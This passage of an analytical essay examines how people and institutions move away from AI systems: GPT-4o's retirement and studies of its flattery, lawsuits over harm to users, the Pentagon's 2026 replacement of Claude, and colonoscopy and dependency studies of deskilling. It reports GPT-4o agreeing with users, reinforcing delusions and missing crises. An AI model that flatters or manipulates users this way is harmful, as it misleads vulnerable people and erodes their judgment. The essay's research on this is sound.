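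But GPT-4o was worse at recognising when someone was in danger. It averaged 8.41 on this measure, against 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 as the child began to reveal it, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Most users would never have had a conversation like that, so they would not have discovered this weakness. Their own experience was good evidence of how the model had treated them, but not of how it treated people in a crisis.

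Keeman and Keeman found almost no difference in empathy, with averages of 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. They conclude that users were wrong to say the newer models had lost their empathy. That conclusion seems too strong, because all three models scored close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and an AI judge may not detect whatever people had valued in GPT-4o.

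People can also feel helped without being better off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). They assigned some participants to discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged them, and gave the rest no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable AI felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They did not feel more understood by other people or become more open to being wrong. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

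That is a small difference, and the agreeable AI did not lead people to spend less time with others. An average over a cross-section of Americans also can't rule out that GPT-4o greatly helped some isolated or depressed users. Still, the trial gives a reason not to treat users' gratitude as proof of benefit, because people in the agreeable group would have praised their AI highly even though it had not helped them on the longer-term measures.

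### Why people go back to a model that flatters them

Cheng and colleagues tested the appeal of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

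| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right, with flattery | Willingness to make amends, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

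Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the first and third experiments, they said they trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or honest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not protect them from its influence.

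Participants stated these intentions after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether they came back. The alternative to flattery was outright disapproval, so part of the effect may be that people dislike criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed the second problem by having 500 people talk briefly to a neutral AI as well as an agreeable one and a challenging one, without telling them which was which. If people had no preference, about a third would have chosen each, but 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was the easiest to talk to.

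The attachment also seems to deepen with use. In the three-week trial, people's sense that the AI understood them rose from session to session, and rose faster with the agreeable AI than with the neutral one, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The evidence that people come to depend on flattery in other ways is weaker. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that over three weeks, participants with a sycophantic AI increasingly used it to interpret themselves and their relationships, but this trend did not differ significantly from those in the other groups.

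### Why the second removal lasted

Attachment is an unusual switching cost. OpenAI could not pay users to stop missing GPT-4o the way an employer can pay for typists to retrain on a new keyboard. Another company's model was no substitute for people who wanted that particular companion. Because attachment grows with use, a company that waits to correct a popular model could find it harder to move each user to the corrected version.

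Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model's behaviour. In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o after three days, which supports this argument. But six months later it removed the model permanently, despite a bigger protest, so the period for correcting GPT-4o had not closed permanently.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had reduced the number of people who would miss the model. After August, new users started with GPT-5 and had no reason to become attached to GPT-4o. Free users could not select it, and paying users had to take extra steps to do so. Those who still used it in January may have been as attached as ever, but there were far fewer of them, so removing it would cause less disruption overall.

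ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000. That is a lot of people to upset, but a small part of OpenAI's business. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity, because it is a share of all users, most of whom could not choose the model. Many who could choose it may have stopped using it only because it was no longer the default.

Unlike the Post Office with Horizon, OpenAI had a replacement that was already working for nearly everyone, and it could switch the old model off centrally. Some protesters wanted to take that power away. About 3.5 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or a way to run GPT-4o independently, for example by having OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept running copies for as long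 as they liked, and the company could not have withdrawn those copies.

Users' attachment therefore delayed the removal of GPT-4o by about six months but did not prevent it. The result might have been different if a large share of paying customers had still been using the model, because OpenAI would have risked losing them.

### The lawsuits

Retiring the model could not undo any harm it had already done. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Associated Press, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). They sued on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. New cases have followed since the retirement. In one from July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder says that the chatbot encouraged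 his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families there do not yet know whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible.

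Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first US state to do so, in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

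The states' suits concern ChatGPT as a whole, so they would matter even though OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o. If the courts make OpenAI pay for the harm caused by flattery, the company will have a financial reason to reduce flattery even when users enjoy it. A settlement that only added protections for teenagers would not give it a financial reason to flatter adults less.

### Whether the successors kept the flattery

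When it announced the retirement, OpenAI said that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". It had worked on the new models' personality and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm, along with preset styles such as "Friendly". OpenAI may have kept the warmth that people missed without the flattery GPT-4o was known for. It may also have brought some of the flattery back, in which case retiring GPT-4o did not fully correct the problem.

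Warmth and flattery can be separated, at least in a single reply. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote flattering and critical replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were, how willing they were to make amends, or how likely they were to use the model again. People's judgment changed because the flattering replies agreed with them. A company could therefore make its model friendlier without doing this harm, but could not remove the harm by making the model colder.

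The same result is less encouraging for a company that hopes to keep users happy with warmth alone, because agreement also made people want to return. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their agreeable and neutral AIs identical instructions about tone, and people still felt better understood by the agreeable one. Some of what users called warmth in GPT-4o may have been agreement. If so, a company that adjusts a new model until it satisfies admirers of the old one could unintentionally restore the flattery.

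Later measurements only partly settle the matter. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini, which came before GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, could be supportive and still detect crises more often than GPT-4o did, but they did not test the two later models or score flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is more relevant because it measured a form of flattery directly. It compared 102 models and found that form of flattery in all of them, including current ones, with no upward trend.

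Flattery of this kind has therefore continued after GPT-4o was retired, though there is no sign that the protests made it worse across the industry. The comparison looked at advice about decisions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is more or less likely than GPT-4o to take a user's side in a quarrel. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI replaced one flattering model with others that also flatter to some degree. In that respect, the retirement resembles a vendor switch more than a class-wide correction, even though the supplier stayed the same.

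OpenAI changed how it checks new models after the April 2025 update. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked the model. This addresses its mistake that month of trusting users' reactions over its testers' doubts. The change will work only if the company is willing to disappoint the people whose ratings and subscriptions it depends on.

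Companies might also get different ratings by asking users a different question. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people who gave their immediate preference favoured a model's original answers over a retrained version's. When asked for a preference that took self-discovery into account, people chose the retrained version more often, but not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT records only the immediate reaction, so a company that wanted the more considered judgment would have to ask for it.

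## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran the model itself. A customer leaving an AI supplier has more work to do, since it has to remove the model from its own software and change how its staff work. The US Department of Defense did this in 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's model. The department had a public deadline, and officials and contractors had predicted how long the job would take, so the case is a rare timed measure of how hard it is for an institution to leave an AI supplier.

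Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "all lawful purposes", but that Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from dealing with it.

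The order came about because the two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on Claude's use, not because of a proxy failure or the quality of Claude's answers.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, hosted Claude on the classified networks, and until early 2026 no other large language model was publicly known to run there.

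Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report and the fullest account of the switching costs, says that Maven included prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Elsewhere in the department, staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software. Some had built agents to sift through data, which are programs in which the model carries out several steps by itself.

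Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and could not fire a weapon. If the Pentagon removed Claude, analysts could still read the underlying databases. By contrast, Post Office branches could not trade without Horizon because it kept the Post Office's accounts.

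A model also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon could take many months. The approval requirement had helped give Claude its position, because no rival had yet been through the process, and it now made Claude harder to replace.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence only in January 2026. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine question, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who wondered what would happen if the software stopped working or refused a request during the next operation.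 Michael also said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", and that its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Shortly before the order, Defense One asked people familiar with the dispute how long the military would have to go without a comparable tool on its classified networks (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) quotes the limit Hegseth set on how long Anthropic would keep providing its services. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters how long certifying a replacement system could take.

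| Forecast or event | Time |
|---|---|
| Defense One's sources: the military regains a tool as powerful as Claude | Three months "or even longer" |
| Hegseth: Anthropic's services end | "No more than six months" |
| Saunders: certification of a replacement system | 12 to 18 months |
| Michael says about 90 percent has moved (10 September) | 195 days after the order |
| The BBC reports that use has ended (5 October) | 220 days after the order |

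The six-month deadline fell at the end of August or in early September, depending on whether the period began with Trump's order or with the formal notice that followed in March. The Pentagon missed it by about five weeks. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the BBC's, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) also relays the BBC's finding that the department had stopped using Claude completely.

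The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to a memo described in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that, within days of the order, an investor in defence start-ups said ten of its companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

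Saunders's forecast looks much too pessimistic, but it was for certifying one system, presumably in ordinary conditions. Reviewers can work on several systems at once, and a defence secretary can give a review priority. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) also made the forecast seem more authoritative by attributing it to users inside the department, whereas in the Reuters report it came from Saunders alone.

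Michael's forecast is harder to judge. Early in the phase-out, he said that workflows on the new models were "very similar" and that disruption would be minimal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. The Pentagon finished the phase-out within months, but "disruption" could mean anything from frustration among a few programmers to slower intelligence work during a war, and the reporting gives no overall measure of either.

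The 90 percent figure has a similar problem, because Michael did not say what it was a percentage of. Suppose ten of the department's systems used Claude, and one of them did half the work. If the department had moved the other nine, it could truthfully report that 90 percent of the systems had moved, even though half the work still depended on Claude.

### When Maven moved

Maven was probably the hardest system to change, and exactly when it moved off Claude is unclear. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". 정's Korean report on the BBC's findings mentions that Maven had contained Claude but does not date the move.

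On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. So if Michael's account is right, Maven probably moved between about June and early August, which is possible but leaves little time for rebuilding and approval.

Michael also had a reason to stress progress. Palantir might have switched Maven's main work to a new model in the summer while some older workflows still used Claude. The hardest part of the job took four or five months if everything had moved by the summer, but more than six if some workflows still used Claude when Michael spoke.

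### What the Pentagon had to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. Adapting everything that people had built around the model was harder. Prompts that produce good results with one model may produce poor ones with another, so someone has to test and often rewrite them. Reuters reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software, and that developers expected to lose the agents they had made.

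Certification was more flexible than outsiders expected. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks, and Michael soon said that the Pentagon had deployed them. The department brought in xAI too. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal on its networks for less sensitive work. Outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers worked faster because their leaders wanted the result or checked less to meet the deadline.

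Staff also had to relearn their work, especially those who had built the most elaborate workflows. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, early in the change. Analysts would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

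Some staff went back to older methods in the meantime. One official told Reuters that people were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had done. This was slower, but it shows the department still had some fallback capacity. Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year, so most analysts would have remembered how they worked before it arrived. An institution that stopped using such a system after ten years might have few analysts who remembered the older methods.

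### Continued use in a war

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump announced the phase-out around the time he approved military strikes on Iran, which began the next day. The military kept using Claude in the war, where AI helped it identify potential targets quickly. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools used in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still described Claude's use in the war as extensive.

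The government had declared a supplier a risk to national security and then relied on it to fight a war. This was not necessarily dangerous, because the dispute was about permitted uses and Claude worked as well in March as it had in January. But if the Pentagon had instead discovered that Claude misread a certain kind of intelligence report, commanders would have had to choose between using a faulty tool during the fighting and losing it when they needed it most. A seven-month phase-out is quick for a large bureaucracy but slow when an error affects the choice of targets.

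### Why some staff waited

Reuters found that some staff were delaying the switch from Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and that some contractors wondered whether to remove it in a way that would let them restore it later. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline.

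Waiting can be a sensible gamble. Suppose leaving costs an agency $10 million if it starts now and $12 million if it rushes at the end. If there is a 30 percent chance that the government will withdraw the order, waiting costs an average of 0.7 × 12 = $8.4 million. Waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of withdrawal is above one in six, so agencies have more reason to start early when they expect the order to last.

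In the spring, Axios reported that some government leaders wanted to keep Anthropic's models, which they credited with much of America's lead over China in military AI, and that people on both sides still saw a way to a deal. Anthropic also went to court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply-chain label and the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The government had also applied the label under a second law, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked that court to reconsider, warning that its decision would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

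The lawsuits mattered more for contractors and other agencies than for the Pentagon's own move away from Claude. Even the ruling against the government let the Pentagon choose another supplier, and the Pentagon had almost finished switching by the time of the appeal decision.

### Whether users preferred the new models

Michael said in September that the change had "been great". By this account, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either. If so, switching improved some things it had been expected to make worse.

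The people who spoke to Reuters in March had said nearly the opposite. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both views could be right, because the rival companies released new versions in the six months between them. But Michael, who ran the negotiations with Anthropic, was defending their outcome and offered no survey or test results. How much users like a model is also a poor measure of how well it analyses intelligence, particularly when companies train models partly to be liked.

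Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents, work inside an email inbox or connect to other programs, so the model itself may account for little of the difference. This suggests that an institution can replace a model and still be far from replacing the convenience that people had built around it.

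### What a second supplier can and cannot protect against

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model. That lesson would hold even without the dispute, since the supplier might have raised its prices, gone out of business or fallen behind its competitors. With several models, the department can move work between them, so no one company can leave it without a tool.

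Suppose each of three suppliers has a 2 percent chance of failing the department in a given year, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02³, or eight in a million. But if there is a 2 percent chance of a fault caused by the way all three train their models, having three suppliers does not reduce that chance.

The Pentagon switched vendors under unusually favourable conditions. A defence secretary had ordered the change, and several companies were eager to take Anthropic's place with models built in broadly similar ways. This is strong evidence that a large institution can end its dependence on one AI supplier in months, even when the model is part of its classified systems and many of its staff want to keep it. The phase-out did not test the harder task of correcting a problem shared by a whole class of models, since the department could keep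 using models of the same kind.

OpenAI ended up adopting some of the terms that had caused the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. After the public and its own staff protested, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

Meanwhile, the department's reliance on language models in general was probably growing. At the September conference where Michael described the move away from Anthropic, another official told Vincent that a new rule required staff in one office to run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

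## AI-assisted colonoscopy and the loss of the skills needed to go back

When the Pentagon withdrew Claude, some staff went back to searching data with Excel because they still remembered how. Going back is harder for people who have forgotten the old way or never learned it. Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have measured this, because hospitals record how well doctors do with and without AI.

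In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

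### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021 for a trial. The centres used the software on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the installation, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

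| Period | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. They suspect that doctors who get used to prompts look less carefully without them. In an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the software was on.

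But the centres changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. With more patients, doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The study had no comparison group of centres without the software.

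Skill loss alone also doesn't easily explain the detection rate with the software on. In randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 points, but the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the time available. Such a change would also explain part of the fall in unaided detection.

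Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate what the software adds, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. A much larger American study gives some reason to doubt this. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 veterans' hospitals that received the software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the hospitals that received it and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The software therefore improved on what the same hospitals had achieved before they had it. The study did not show whether their doctors became worse at working without the software.

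*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The researchers who ran that study have since written that they designed it to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

### Doctors who gave the software up

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether doctors can go back to working without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

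| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with odds of detection up to 24 percent lower than before. A lasting loss as large as the 31 percent in Poland looks unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

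Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the software back tomorrow may pay less attention today, then recover once it is permanently withdrawn. Such lapses would endanger patients on AI-free days but would be only a small obstacle to withdrawing the software.

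The evidence from the less experienced group is weaker. Three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors were also still learning during the roughly two-year trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas became better at it. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

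None of these doctors had come to rely on AI for everything. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing a large share of their work without it, and the Norwegians had it for months rather than years. Nobody has yet tested doctors who have used the software in every colonoscopy for ten years.

### What carries over to approval-trained AI

The colonoscopy studies can show how people change when they work with a capable tool. A doctor's attention could wander whether the tool had learned from medical images or from users' ratings. The studies reveal nothing about flattery, though, because detection software doesn't learn from users' approval, and a laboratory can check whether a growth it marked was an adenoma.

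There is reason to expect larger losses of skill from chatbots. Colonoscopy software only spots growths, and the doctor still steers the camera, judges what is on the screen and removes the growth. A chatbot can write a whole report or work through a whole diagnosis. Hospitals also track detection rates, so they can notice a decline within months, whereas few employers measure how well their staff reason without AI.

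The detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer. Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that it has been a good one because doctors who inspect the bowel thoroughly find more adenomas. Software can raise the rate by marking tiny growths already in view, without anyone inspecting more of the bowel. Henry and East also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without the software and 16 with it. The team added that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed. Both sides agree that nobody knows whether the software prevents cancer. A hospital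 that tracked only the detection rate could therefore conclude that AI had made its doctors better when their patients were no safer.

### What students and pilots lost

Unlike detection software, GPT-4 went through approval training. Park and colleagues, whose mathematical model of dependency draws on both fields, describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions scored 17 percent lower in an exam without AI than students who had never had access. Another group, who used a version that acted as a tutor and gave hints instead of direct answers, did not score lower.

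The students in the first group had let GPT-4 do the work they would have learned from, so they had missed learning the mathematics rather than forgotten it. A school could prevent this by changing how the system helps, without giving it up. But students may well prefer a version that gives them the answer, and if they do, training on their ratings would favour that version even though it teaches them less.

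Pilots have used automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. People who use AI mainly for thinking may therefore also have trouble working without it.

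### A model in which dependency becomes permanent

Park and colleagues turn these observations into two equations. They measure people's capability, $H$, and the share of work they delegate to AI, $D$, on scales from 0 to 1. Capability changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first part is learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves. It proceeds at a rate $\alpha$ and is faster for people who already have some skill. The small number $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start learning. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate $\beta$ on the work people delegate.

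Delegation changes according to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma\,(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D),$$

where $K$ is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others around them delegate. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of these two influences.

As long as $K$ is below 1, a society can settle in either of two stable states. In the first, people have full capability and delegate nothing ($H=1$, $D=0$). If a few of them try the AI, they soon stop because they do the work better themselves. In the second, people delegate everything and have no capability left ($H=0$, $D=1$). They never learn because they never practise, so the AI always looks like the better choice.

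Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation between them, and found that average capability dropped steeply as the AI improved.

| AI capability, $K$ | Average human capability, $H$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They place the threshold near 0.85, where capability falls fastest. The equations alone produce no sudden change at that point, and full capability remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. Capability collapses earlier in the simulation because random variation pushes some simulated people past the point of recovery. In other versions of the simulation, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

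To compare real systems with the threshold, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by human scores on four tests, including a medical exam and a bar exam. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96, which would already put society past the threshold. But a high exam score doesn't mean that people can hand over that share of a doctor's or lawyer's work. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that the evidence so far supports their rates of forgetting, but not the threshold or the two stable states.

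### How long recovery takes in the model

The paper's most alarming conclusion is that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This can be checked against the first equation. If people stop using AI altogether, $D$ is 0, and the time they need to get from no capability to half of full capability is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{1/2}\frac{dH}{(H+0.01)(1-H)} = \frac{\ln 102}{1.01\,\alpha} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}.$$

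Park and colleagues give a timescale of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, which is about 22 times longer. They appear to have assumed that people keep learning at their initial speed. In their own equation, people learn faster as they gain skill, and at a tenth of full capability they already learn ten times as fast as they did at zero. With the learning rate from the simulations, $\alpha = 0.05$, recovery takes about 92 units of time, compared with 2,000 in the paper. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same $\varepsilon$.

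If $\varepsilon$ were a hundred times smaller, starting from nothing would be harder, but recovery would take only twice as long, $9.2/\alpha$. Recovery becomes impossible only if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero.

Whether 4.6/$\alpha$ means weeks or centuries therefore depends almost entirely on $\alpha$. Park and colleagues estimate it at 0.013 from school test scores. If that is a rate per year, recovery takes about 350 years, with a margin of error from 120 to 570. But when they fit the model to the Polish colonoscopy data, measuring time in weeks, they simply set $\alpha$ to 1. Taken literally, this means a doctor with no skill would get halfway back in less than five weeks.

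Ordinary schooling suggests a much faster rate than 0.013. Children who arrive at school unable to add can often do algebra ten years later. If that counts as half of full capability, $\alpha$ is about 0.46 a year, about 35 times the estimate from the test scores. But children have teachers, which a society that had lost a skill completely would lack, so the survival of teachers matters much more than any of the constants in the equation.

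The calculation also assumes that people stay away from the AI. In the model they wouldn't choose to, because they would be worse than the AI at the start of their recovery and would begin to delegate again. The trap is therefore real, but it comes from incentives, and a rule that kept some people practising would make it possible to escape.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a rival model, in which skill recovers steadily once a worker stops using AI, however little is left. Some workers in the model still lose all their skill and never regain it, because whoever decides how they work keeps finding AI more productive than a novice. Experienced workers doing the same job can keep their skills, since their judgment still adds something. Managers who care only about the next few quarters make the losses worse.

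### Why internet use is a poor measure of delegation

The learning rate behind the "centuries" comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues took 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and used the spread of internet access in each country as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in scores.

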